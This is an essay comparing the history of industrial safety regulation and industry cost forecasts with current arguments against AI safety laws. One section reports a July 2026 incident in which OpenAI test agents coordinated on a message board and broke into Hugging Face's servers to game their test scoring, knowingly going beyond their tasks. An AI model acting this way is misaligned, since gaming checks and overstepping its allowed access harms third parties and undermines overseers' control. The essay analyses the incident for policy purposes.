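In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a book on accident prevention that supported the competence argument with a figure drawn from research. He attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to people's unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 percent to unpreventable causes. Safety professionals quoted these numbers for the rest of the century.

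Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, examined how Heinrich had produced his figures. Heinrich took 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners and assigned one cause to each accident. By his own account, he never assigned both a personal and a mechanical cause to the same accident. Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find the underlying research, and a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book told him that he had never had it either. Manuele also doubted that the files could have supported the figures. Insurance claims rarely recorded causes, and when he reviewed more than 1,700 accident investigations, about 80 percent had inadequate information about causes.

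The main problem was the rule of one cause per accident. Manuele quotes a safety manual's figures from Pennsylvania for 1953, which allowed several causes per case. Of nearly 92,000 injuries, hazardous conditions contributed to 92 percent of the nonfatal ones and unsafe acts to 93 percent, so at least 85 percent of the nonfatal injuries must have involved both. An investigator limited to one cause per injury could have blamed workers for 93 percent of them or conditions for 92 percent, by assigning every mixed case to the same side. The percentages may be this high partly because the report form invited officials to enter one cause of each kind. Either way, a figure like Heinrich's depends on how the investigator classifies accidents that have both kinds of cause.

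Manuele prefers a rule he attributes to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of problems come from the system and 15 percent from the worker. He says his own reading of the 1,700 investigations supports this. But by his account most of those reports were too poor to establish causes, so they are weak evidence for this figure too.

Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes some of Heinrich's defenders. One points out that an unsafe act need not be deliberate, since the employer may have supplied bad training or the wrong tools. Heinrich himself wrote that management was best placed to prevent accidents and should take responsibility for doing so, but others concluded from his number that employers had nothing to do. Bruce Main, a safety engineer, recalled an insurance broker telling managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts caused 85 to 95 percent of accidents.

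Employers who opposed the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act took a similar figure to Congress. The Cry Wolf Project's *Occupational Safety and Health Act Quotes* records Paul Hafer of the National Association of Manufacturers telling a Senate subcommittee that, by one estimate, 75 percent or more of accidental injuries came from a negligent or unsafe act by the individual involved. He said the wish to work safely "must come from within" and that threatening employers with penalties could not impose it. But a fine for an open gear is meant to get the gear covered, and the cover protects workers whether or not they wish to work safely.

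*Nation's Business*, the magazine of the US Chamber of Commerce, had a better point in April 1968, when it attacked an earlier version of the legislation by saying that no law against employers would stop a worker from taking a short cut or shedding safety shoes. That is true of shoes, and workers do bypass guards on machines. According to Main, they often do so because of the machine's design, for instance when the only way to clear a jam is to defeat the safety switch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes an answer from a 1915 text by Hansen, which proposed that where safety depends on something the operator does, the machine should not run until the operator has done it.

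### What skill can do

Skill and training do reduce harm, as Eastman's own cases show. Of the six workers who died while putting belts on moving shafts, four were new to the work. Two of those four had been in a factory for only a few days, and the other two were fourteen-year-old boys. At U.S. Steel's South Works in Chicago, accident rates for immigrants between 1906 and 1910 were double those for English speakers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*. Immigrants also got the most dangerous jobs, so language and inexperience account for only part of the gap.

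Skill matters most where nobody can enclose the hazard. The men who put up the steel frames of skyscrapers worked on narrow beams and rarely fell, though five died that year. Nine linemen died from electric shock, and no inquest found anyone at fault. But even good workers could not avoid every hazard. Steel mills broke up scrap by dropping a heavy weight on it, which sent chunks of iron flying. Andrew Antonik, who lost a leg to one, said the men could dodge them by day but could not see them well enough at night. Only the newer machines of this kind had fences.

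Even if incompetence caused nearly every accident, employers would still choose whom to hire, how long to train them and how fast to run the line, and the law could require them to do these things properly. Eastman proposed minimum standards of age, experience and physical fitness for dangerous jobs, though she expected them to be hard to enforce. The competence argument, if taken seriously, supports rules of this kind rather than no rules.

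### Ng and the electric motor

In the AI debate, some people make this argument by blaming those who misuse AI, and others by trusting the companies that build it.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, made the argument about misuse when he opposed S.B. 1047. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he imagined a law that held motor manufacturers liable for any harm anyone did with a motor. Manufacturers would close or build motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng credits the underlying principle, that safety is a property of applications and not of models, to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In TIME he added that no provider can guarantee that nobody will ever use its technology for harm.

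In a statement on a US Senate website, Ng said that medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe, that underwriting software should be fair, and that legislators should regulate accordingly. But he dismisses binding rules on the model itself. He seems right about much of the harm that people do with AI. A law against deceptive political deepfakes can punish whoever makes one, whichever model they used, while anyone writing a rule for the model would have to anticipate every lie.

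His analogy fits S.B. 1047 less well, because the bill asked developers only to take precautions such as testing a model, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse it. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead compared AI to explosives, which also have good and bad uses and which governments do not let people make and sell without restriction.

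Whether a model is more like a motor or dynamite depends on how much harm it can do before anyone builds a product around it. A motor by itself is nearly harmless, so it makes sense to wait and regulate the products that contain one, such as blenders, whereas dynamite is dangerous even in the warehouse. In 2024 Ng could reasonably say that AI models were closer to motors.

Kroll and colleagues agree with him that nobody can certify safety by testing a component, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson about blame. They describe a habit, going back to factory owners and machine designers, of pushing responsibility down to whoever stood nearest the accident. In 2018 an Uber automated car failed to recognize a cyclist and hit and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver, like Kost, may have been inattentive, but people are known to be bad at watching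 a machine that nearly always works. Kroll and colleagues do not support S.B. 1047's approach either. They reject the question of risk "from AI" in itself and want to focus on the organizations that build and use it.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Any policy that leaves precautions to AI developers assumes that competent developers can be relied on to control their systems, though few people say so outright. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had misused the agents, and nobody had built them into a product.

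According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, and had deliberately given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, so the break-in did not improve their results.

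METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own account agrees on the main facts, including that the agents under investigation gained full control of a Hugging Face server.

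A defender of the competence argument could point to mistakes made by people at OpenAI. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know the board's significance. By July 8 the agents had another board. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

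Heinrich looked for the nearest cause that was easiest to prevent, and here he would probably have picked the decision of June 27. The remedy would be to retrain the staff on call. But much had gone wrong before anyone looked at that alert. During training, OpenAI had inadvertently rewarded models for getting round obstacles by illegitimate means. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents could reach one another through a service they all shared. METR has since called for independent investigations to trace incidents like this back to particular training runs and determine whether the developer's fixes address the cause, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

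A more careful company might have avoided this break-in. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But OpenAI is one of the most skilled developers in the world, and in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. If avoiding such incidents takes more competence than these three companies have, a legislature cannot assume that developers will have it.

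OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that this happened in a laboratory with the safeguards turned down, and that it did not affect customer data or products. The incident is weak evidence of how well the company controls the models it sells. It also complicates the case for regulation, because it happened during a safety test, and S.B. 1047 would have required safety testing. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities, but does not require laboratories that can contain them, could lead to more break-ins.

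The AI counterpart of a fence would be a test environment that keeps agents contained even when they probe it and staff misread an alert. OpenAI's changes were mostly of this kind. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more automated monitoring. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). S.B. 53, which was already in force, sets no standard for test environments. California, which sued the company over the incident in November, argues that adequate safeguards should have been there already. OpenAI made the changes without a statute that required them, but only after the break-in, although its staff had first seen the message board in May.

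## The common-sense argument: sensible people need no rules

People use the competence argument to blame somebody for a past accident, but they use the common-sense argument to predict that a proposed law will change nothing. Those who predict this may mean that the precaution is obvious, that owners already take it out of self-interest, or that existing law deals with the owners who don't. Each of these claims has been true of some hazards.

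### Obvious precautions

A cover over a gear is one of the most obvious precautions, and Massachusetts made gear guards compulsory in 1877. Some thirty years later U.S. Steel, the giant of the steel industry, was announcing them as an achievement. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* quotes a company report saying that everything was now covered "where open gears were the rule a few years ago".

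A danger can also be obvious to one sensible person and not to another. A sixteen-year-old whom Eastman calls Angelo Guira worked in a steel mill near Pittsburgh, pulling a lever to clear red-hot pipes from a trough. One day a second pipe arrived before he had cleared the first, and the collision drove a pipe through his body. The day foreman had told him that the spot where he sat was dangerous, but the night foreman let him sit there. The company put up a guard plate after he died. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay from a blog about the history of technology, retells his story. It also reports that at another steel company, employees with less than thirty days' experience had accidents at twelve times the average rate, which suggests that new workers may not know about dangers that experienced workers think too obvious to mention.

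Common sense protects people only from dangers they already know about, and some hazards were invisible to everyone on the shop floor. Alice Hamilton, a doctor investigating industrial disease for the state of Illinois around 1910, described a Bulgarian immigrant who emptied pans of white lead powder for five weeks without a respirator. Nobody had told him that the dust on his hands and mustache was poisonous. Another man, who wet his fingers in his mouth while making lead paste for batteries, was severely ill after ten days. At one enamelware plant, 92 of the 148 men she examined had definite or probable lead poisoning. Until Hamilton traced a hospital patient to such a plant, nobody had counted enameling among the lead trades, and American medical experts didn't consider industrial disease a serious problem.

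### What "Safety First" achieved

The best evidence that self-interest can make workplaces safer is the American voluntary safety movement. U.S. Steel's safety officials began meeting annually in 1906. Two years later the company created a central committee that could inspect every plant and set safety rules for it, and the company spent about $750,000 a year on improvements, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The committee received 6,000 suggestions and adopted 90 percent of them. Within a few years the accident rate fell by 43 percent. Inland Steel soon reported a drop of 55 percent, and Jones and Laughlin one of 71 percent.

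Employers then founded the National Safety Council (historians date its founding anywhere from 1911 to 1915), which spread U.S. Steel's slogan, "Safety First", to other industries. Aldrich, an economist and historian of American work safety, finds that injuries in steelmaking fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and that the death rate fell by two-thirds.

Companies hired full-time safety engineers, who built machines that would not start unless the guard was in place, reversing gears that cleared a jam without anyone reaching in, and levers that stopped the machine if somebody bumped them. Buyers came to prefer tools with these features, and toolmakers eventually sold guards as standard. Aldrich estimates that such technology and practices cut injury rates by about half between 1926 and 1945, after allowing for shorter hours and lower turnover.

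The Roots of Progress uses this record to make the strongest case for self-interest. State inspectors deserve little of the credit, since a state typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand shops. In the essay's account, safety improved because accidents became more expensive for employers. Workers' compensation, which the states adopted from 1911, raised an employer's cost for a death from a few hundred dollars to a few thousand, and managers who had been fighting lawsuits started preventing injuries. The essay adds that no legislature could have written rules specific enough to enforce and flexible enough to fit every factory.

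This is persuasive about how to regulate, but it undercuts the claim that self-interest makes law unnecessary, because legislatures had set the new price. Suppose a guard costs $100 a year and prevents one death every twenty years, and that a death costs the victim's family $5,000 in lost wages. The guard then saves families $250 a year on average. But if the company pays compensation for only one death in five, as a journalist estimated for U.S. Steel in 1907, and pays $1,000 when it does, the guard saves the company only $10 a year, so a sensible owner would not buy it.

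U.S. Steel began its safety work before the compensation laws, so a company can act without a statute. But its size and the attention of journalists made it sensitive to criticism, unions were growing quickly, and weaker competition in steel had freed money for safety. *A Discussion of Workplace Injury and Illness Trends* (2026), a column in AIST's Iron & Steel Technology, still gives much of the credit to the public outcry after the Pittsburgh Survey. Few other employers felt as much pressure or had as much money to spare.

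### Where the voluntary movement stopped

Aldrich's injury rates, in injuries per million hours worked, show both the progress and its end.

| Industry | 1931 | 1939 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18.9 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Coal mining | 89.9 | 69.5 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 42.6 |

Manufacturing was slightly more dangerous in 1970 than in 1939. This was partly because the boom of the 1960s brought in many inexperienced workers, but the boom also shows how fragile the voluntary gains were. Coal mining kept getting safer, though its injury rate was still almost three times that of manufacturing.

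Large firms had led the movement, and small ones mostly didn't follow. Many small firms paid the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, so a safer shop saved them nothing. *Liberalism at Work*, a history of OSHA, cites a later estimate that almost all workplaces with fewer than 500 employees, which employed about four-fifths of American workers, had no organized prevention program. Members of the National Safety Council had lower injury rates than other firms, but *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, written for Congress in the 1980s, points out that safe companies may have been more likely to join.

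Even in large plants, voluntary safety efforts tended to stop short of expensive repairs. One union member told Congress that managers listened politely to his plant's safety committee and fixed "minor stuff" without trouble, but that anything costing a lot of money led to "a lot of difficulties". Company medical programs concentrated on injuries and on screening out unfit workers, and did little about disease.

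By the 1960s, business-dominated safety organizations had turned the common-sense argument into a doctrine, which *Liberalism at Work* summarizes. The doctrine held that employers were enlightened guardians of their workers because accidents cost them money. Small firms might fall short, but education would fix that. Government codes would do harm, since firms would spend their effort on compliance instead of training.

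Federal inspections came close to testing this doctrine. The Department of Labor set safety requirements for government contractors and took many of them from the American National Standards Institute, a private body that trade associations controlled, so it was largely checking companies against industry's own idea of good practice. In fiscal year 1969, it found violations at 95 percent of the establishments it inspected, and it penalized two firms. Inspectors visited fewer than 5 percent of the workplaces covered by the law each year, perhaps the worst ones, and many violations must have been trivial. Still, if sensible firms were already doing what their trade associations recommended, inspectors should have found many more firms in compliance.

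### Other people's mistakes and other firms' savings

A craftsman with hand tools could reasonably look after himself. In a factory, somebody might start a machine without knowing that a repairman was working on it, or move a rail car while a man was underneath. Both people could be acting sensibly on what they could see. The Roots of Progress calls what was missing "systems thinking". The remedy is a procedure that binds everyone, such as not restarting a machine until the repairman has signed it off, and one worker can't create that just by being sensible.

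Competition also discouraged precautions, because a firm that paid for one had higher costs than a rival that skipped it, unless the precaution also saved money. In coal, where precautions were expensive and many firms were small, owners saw little return on them. When Pennsylvania banned beta-naphthylamine, which causes cancer, a plant in another state soon began to make it.

Railroads are the best counterexample. Air brakes and automatic couplers made freight trains more productive as well as safer, and the companies started installing them after 1888, five years before Congress required them. Deaths from coupling cars fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 1.20 in 1895 and 0.78 in 1901. The companies already had an interest in adopting the safer equipment, and the law mainly sped up its adoption.

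### Existing law before 1970

British mill owners' defenders had said that injured people could sue under the common law. American employers also owed their workers a duty of care, which included providing safe tools and competent colleagues and warning of unusual hazards. But an injured worker who sued usually needed testimony from fellow workers, whom the employer could fire, and then had to overcome the three defenses that Eastman described. One contemporary estimated that only 15 percent of injured employees recovered damages.

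In the 1960s "existing law" meant state regulation, which covered about 90 percent of workers on paper. The states that answered a 1968 survey spent an average of 48 cents per worker per year on it, and most states had more game wardens than safety inspectors. New York, which had one of the stronger programs, found more than 10,000 violations in 1968, referred 442 cases to prosecutors and obtained six fines. People who opposed a new federal law because the states already had laws were right that those laws existed, but the states did little to enforce them in factories.

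### "Don't build one"

In the AI debate, the common-sense argument is usually that nobody would be foolish enough to build or release a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that also appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. He wrote that stories in which an AI destroys humanity by following a badly chosen goal require people who can design an all-powerful machine, yet are "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. Real engineers, he argued, develop technology in steps and test it before they use it. His advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "Don't build one."

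Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same in Paris in June 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared worrying about AI with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jets extremely safe, but they worked under aviation authorities that must certify each type of engine before airlines can use it.

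Pinker is right that almost nobody would hand over the universe to an untested machine, but the people in the scenarios he now disputes are not that careless. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved" and kills nearly everyone later. The builders in that story have good reason to think their system is safe. The story may be implausible for other reasons, but it doesn't depend on the builders being foolish. As with lead dust, the question is whether sensible people could see the danger.

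Pinker's safeguard, testing before use, is also less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test. In 2018 he correctly observed that no program had yet made a move toward taking over the lab.

LeCun's version assumes that people who believe a system is unsafe will stop building it. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) lists recent evidence against this, although he expects no extinction. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The companies kept building AI after his statement, and after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

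Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies stopped on their own, the companies behind them would catch up and the industry would take more risks. He thinks a company can afford costly precautions only while it has a lead and some market power. An AI firm sponsored the post, and Decker thinks AI will not be able to kill everyone for at least three years, but his reasoning fits the history of workplace safety. U.S. Steel faced weaker competition and could spend freely on safety, while small coal operators could not. If Decker is right, companies that each behave sensibly can together produce a result none of them would choose, and a rule that binds them all would change that.

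LeCun dismisses warnings from inside the industry as self-interested. In May 2026, by then the founder of AMI Labs, he told people not to listen to AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful, according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026). He was talking about predictions of job losses, so the remark is only indirect evidence that he still holds his 2023 view of extinction. The incentive he describes is real, but Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the same leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

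Pinker has not changed his mind about extinction. He declined Alexander's September 2026 challenge to a public debate, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". The letter's subheading, however, acknowledges that "the dangers of AI are real". In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict on the exchange, Robbins (2026) interprets both men as wanting AI regulated but not banned. If that is correct, Pinker dismisses the extinction scenario but not binding rules, and opponents of regulation cannot count him as an ally.

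### The off switch

LeCun also said in Paris that AI would still run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch". Pinker's example was the film *2001*, in which an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. They are right that people can cut the power to a data center.

Anyone in a Victorian cotton mill could run to the engine and stop it, but a shaft turning 160 times a minute killed a man before anybody got there. An off switch protects people only if somebody notices the danger in time and decides to use it. OpenAI could have shut down its test agents at any moment in the weeks before the break-in, but the staff who saw the early warnings let the tests go on.

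A developer also cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. S.B. 1047 took account of this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled, as Lessig (2024) explains in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that build on open models, and Meta, where LeCun worked, was among the companies that opposed it. Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, compared the duty to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers. If switching off a dangerous system is as easy as LeCun suggested, a developer should have little trouble meeting a legal duty to be able to do it.

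### Published safety frameworks and ordinary liability

Many AI companies publish their own safety frameworks, and Lessig expected every developer large enough to be covered by S.B. 1047 to say that it already had safety protocols. He took this as a reason to pass the bill, which would have made "real what the companies say they are already doing" by adding outside auditors and whistleblower protections. He doubted that promises were enough because people in the industry had said that its guidelines were often inadequate, and whistleblowers had revealed that some companies were not following their own guidelines.

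California has since required the companies to publish their safety rules, but they still write the rules themselves. OpenAI had safety rules when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it decided afterwards to rewrite them. The government contractors of 1969 also had good written standards, and inspectors had to visit to find out how many had ignored them. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those visits is the annual audit that Illinois will require.

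The claim that ordinary liability law is enough has more substance. A developer whose carelessness hurts people may already have to pay damages, and Lessig argues that S.B. 1047 largely wrote down this existing duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risk. If he is right, it is hard to argue both that current law covers AI and that the bill would have crushed the industry. The bill's supporters also can't claim to have invented the duty, but they wanted to add enforcement before any harm occurred, through protocols, audits and the power to shut a model down.

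The history of factory safety suggests when liability can work without that addition. Once compensation was automatic, liability worked best for large firms with frequent accidents, because they and their insurers could see what each hazard cost. AI companies might learn in the same way from lawsuits over a cyberattack or a chatbot's fatal error. But S.B. 1047 addressed mass casualties and damage above $500 million. Insurers have no record of such claims to use in setting premiums, and a disaster could easily cost more than the developer is worth.

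## The cost argument: safety rules will ruin the industry

A lawmaker who accepts that a hazard is real, and that sensible owners will not remove it unprompted, must still ask what a rule would cost. In the 1850s, mill owners said that fencing high shafts would end their trade, although casing a shaft cost a shilling a foot or less, according to the inspectors' bills. Opponents of AI laws say that safety duties will crush start-ups and hand the lead to China. Both groups treat three claims as one: that compliance is expensive, that it will close firms, and that foreign or less careful rivals will take the trade. Compliance nearly always costs something, and a rule can be worth a high cost, so the case against a law rests mostly on closures and lost trade. For older laws, there is now a record to check those forecasts against.

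### Senior's last hour

In 1837 campaigners were pressing Parliament to limit work in the mills to ten hours a day. At the time, mills could run for twelve hours on weekdays and nine on Saturdays. Nassau Senior, an economist and former Oxford professor, toured the cotton districts and sent the government a calculation in which the owner's whole net profit came from the last hour of the day.

In *Letters on the Factory Act*, Senior supposes a mill with £100,000 of capital, of which £80,000 is in the building and machinery and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. The owner spends and recovers the £20,000 every two months or so, which comes to about £100,000 a year, and sells the goods for £115,000. After £5,000 for wear on the mill and machinery, the net profit is £10,000. Senior divides the working day into twenty-three half hours, each producing £5,000 of the year's goods. The first twenty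 cover materials and wages, the next covers wear, and the last two produce the profit. He concludes that shortening the day by an hour would eliminate the profit.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, as Senior reckoned | 10½ hours, if materials and wages fall with hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
| Wear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
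| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £8,700 |

Senior's mistake is to keep the row for materials and wages at £100,000, even though a mill that stops an hour earlier uses less cotton and coal. He wrote that almost all the workers were paid by the piece, so the wage bill would fall too. If both fall in proportion to hours, the owner loses about 13 percent of the profit, and slightly less if the machines also wear out more slowly. Workers would bear much of the cost through lower earnings. For a thirteen-hour day, Senior correctly added a proportional £2,600 to the £20,000, but he made no matching subtraction for a shorter day.

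Senior called a ten-hour law "utterly ruinous". He thought prices would rise and the industry would first lose its foreign market, which took three-quarters of its output, and never regain it. He had even met an owner who was preparing to open a mill in the Tyrol if sub-inspectors won the right to enter every part of a factory. People without money in cotton also expected the worst. According to Senior, Leonard Horner, the inspector who later fought the owners over shafts, agreed that a ten-hour day would be disastrous. But one earlier forecast had already failed. Owners had feared that the 1833 Act would lead mills everywhere to dismiss their children under thirteen, and Senior found only four that had done so.

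Parliament passed a ten-hour law in 1847 and settled in 1850 on a sixty-hour week, an average of ten hours a day. By Senior's method, this should have left owners unable even to replace worn-out machinery. The British cotton industry kept growing for decades. Faster machines and new markets contributed a lot to that growth, so it does not prove that shorter hours cost owners nothing, but it does show that they did not ruin the industry.

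### Vinyl chloride, 1974

The best-documented American forecast of ruin concerned vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the B. F. Goodrich company reported that three workers from one plant had died of a very rare liver cancer. In April OSHA cut the legal limit for the gas in the air from 500 parts per million to 50, and then proposed to allow no detectable amount.

The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had already said in March that anything below 50 would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", in a quotation collected by the Cry Wolf Project. The project looks for predictions that failed, so its collection doesn't show how often industry is wrong, but newspapers at the time reported similar claims. Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, quoted a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco who told OSHA's hearing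 that the proposal was "unrealistic and impossible". The industry warned that 2.2 million jobs would disappear if the plants that turned vinyl chloride into products shut down. That figure may have been a fair count of the people who depended on the plastic, but using it as a forecast of job losses assumed that the plants would shut down, which was the point in dispute.

OSHA's own technical consultant, the Snell company, gave the industry's case more weight. According to the Second Circuit's appeals ruling on the standard, *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), Snell estimated that reducing average exposure to between 2 and 5 parts per million would raise the price of the gas by about 4 percent, from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound. Reducing it to an undetectable level would raise the price by about 72 percent, to 12.71 cents. Snell doubted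 that PVC plants could get below 10 parts per million. In October 1974 OSHA set the limit at 1 anyway. The official who issued the standard admitted that everybody's projections, including those of the unions that supported him, were "essentially conjectural". The court rejected the manufacturers' challenge.

The industry complied within about eighteen months, though OSHA had allowed for seven years. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, puts the forecast cost at around $1 billion and the actual cost at $228 million to $278 million. Plants sealed leaks, improved their ventilation and automated some of the work. Within a year, one company was selling a "stripping" process that the forecasts had left out, which improved production and cut exposure. The Tenneco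 vice president had told the hearing that the industry was losing 5 percent of its product to leaks, so sealing them left more plastic to sell, which offset part of the cost.

### Cotton dust, lead and three other rules

Cotton dust gives textile workers a crippling lung disease. In 1978 OSHA cut the dust allowed in yarn-making to a fifth of the old limit. The textile industry was already losing ground to foreign competitors, so it seemed a likely industry for a safety rule to ruin. OSHA expected compliance to cost $280.3 million a year, but it cost $82.8 million. The agency had assumed that mills would add covers and ventilation to their old machines. Many instead bought faster machines to stay competitive, and these also gave off less dust. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the share of workers with the disease fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

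The low figure depends partly on how one counts the costs. Mills that would have modernized anyway got their dust control almost free, but an industry with no reason to buy new machines would have paid more. OSHA also overestimated the number of exposed workers.

The office compared forecast and outcome for eight standards, leaning toward rules that people had expected to be costly or difficult. Five of them give figures that can be set side by side, at least roughly:

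| Standard and industry | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (gas and PVC makers) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textiles) | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Modestly more |
| Lead, 1978 (recycling smelters) | $150 million in equipment, in 1992 dollars | At most $20 million by early 1994 |

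In six of the eight cases, industry had argued that it could not live with the rule. The office found that very few companies closed mainly because of a rule. Foreign competition did not produce the predicted losses either. The foundries faced strong foreign competitors, and they complied mostly by switching to resins with less formaldehyde. Their suppliers then built up an export business in those resins.

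Lead is the exception, and its figures in the table are misleading without an explanation. Smelters that recycle old batteries spent little because most of them did not comply. Sixteen years after the rule, the air in most plants still exceeded the old limit, which was four times the new one. Owners relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing, and the lead in workers' blood did fall, helped by environmental rules that cut lead everywhere. The new smelting methods that OSHA had counted on never arrived. Many small smelters closed because of a collapse in the price of lead combined with environmental and safety rules. The office thought that more would have closed if owners had spent what OSHA expected. The claim that compliance closes firms was at least partly right for lead, but weak enforcement obscured the extent.

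### Why forecasts ran high

A broader review, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), found errors in the same direction. It compared agencies' cost forecasts with the findings of later studies for 28 rules, most of them environmental. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3.

Their forecasts of the cost of each unit of improvement, such as a ton of pollution avoided, were much better. Among federal environmental and workplace rules, these were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules did less than planned, either because there was less pollution to remove than the agency thought or because firms didn't comply. This is the main reason a 1976 standard for coke ovens cost far less than forecast. The benefits of such rules were also smaller,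 so defenders of regulation claim too much when they cite the 14 rules as proof that safety is cheap.

In the working paper behind the article, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) describe several other reasons agencies overestimate costs. Agencies mostly assume that technology won't improve. OSHA has to convince a court that firms can meet a standard, and it is safer to cite existing equipment than a possible future invention. Agencies also get most of their data, directly or indirectly, from the industry that will have to pay, and they sometimes publish the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. The comments they receive also push estimates up. In a set of water-pollution rules from the 1970s, nearly all the detailed comments came from the affected companies, and with each draft the rules became looser and the cost estimates rose. Agencies also tend to soften rules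 at the last minute without recalculating the cost.

Industry's own forecasts were worse. Before the US limited sulfur dioxide from power plants, some in the industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 companies could buy the right to emit a ton for about $150. The working paper also mentions an estimate that a limit on one pesticide residue would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

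Delay makes it harder to compare predicted costs with actual ones. When industry warns of ruin and the government postpones the rule, engineers can use the time to find a cheaper method, which makes the warning look exaggerated. The warning might have been closer to the truth if the rule had taken effect at once. This probably happened with ozone-depleting chemicals, since companies worked hard on substitutes during the two years the government spent writing the rule.

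Some rules did cost more than expected. The rear-window brake light on American cars cost about twice the official forecast. In a program that made drivers have their cars' emissions tested, repairs cost slightly more than planned and removed far less pollution. All these comparisons count only direct spending. They leave out managers' time and the investments that firms never made, and economic models designed to include such effects put the total cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above the direct cost. *Presume Much*, from the Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, fairly points out that regulators can also overestimate benefits. Later reviews by the same research group, Resources for the Future, found that regulators had done so by at least a quarter in 10 of 22 cases, and had underestimated benefits in six.

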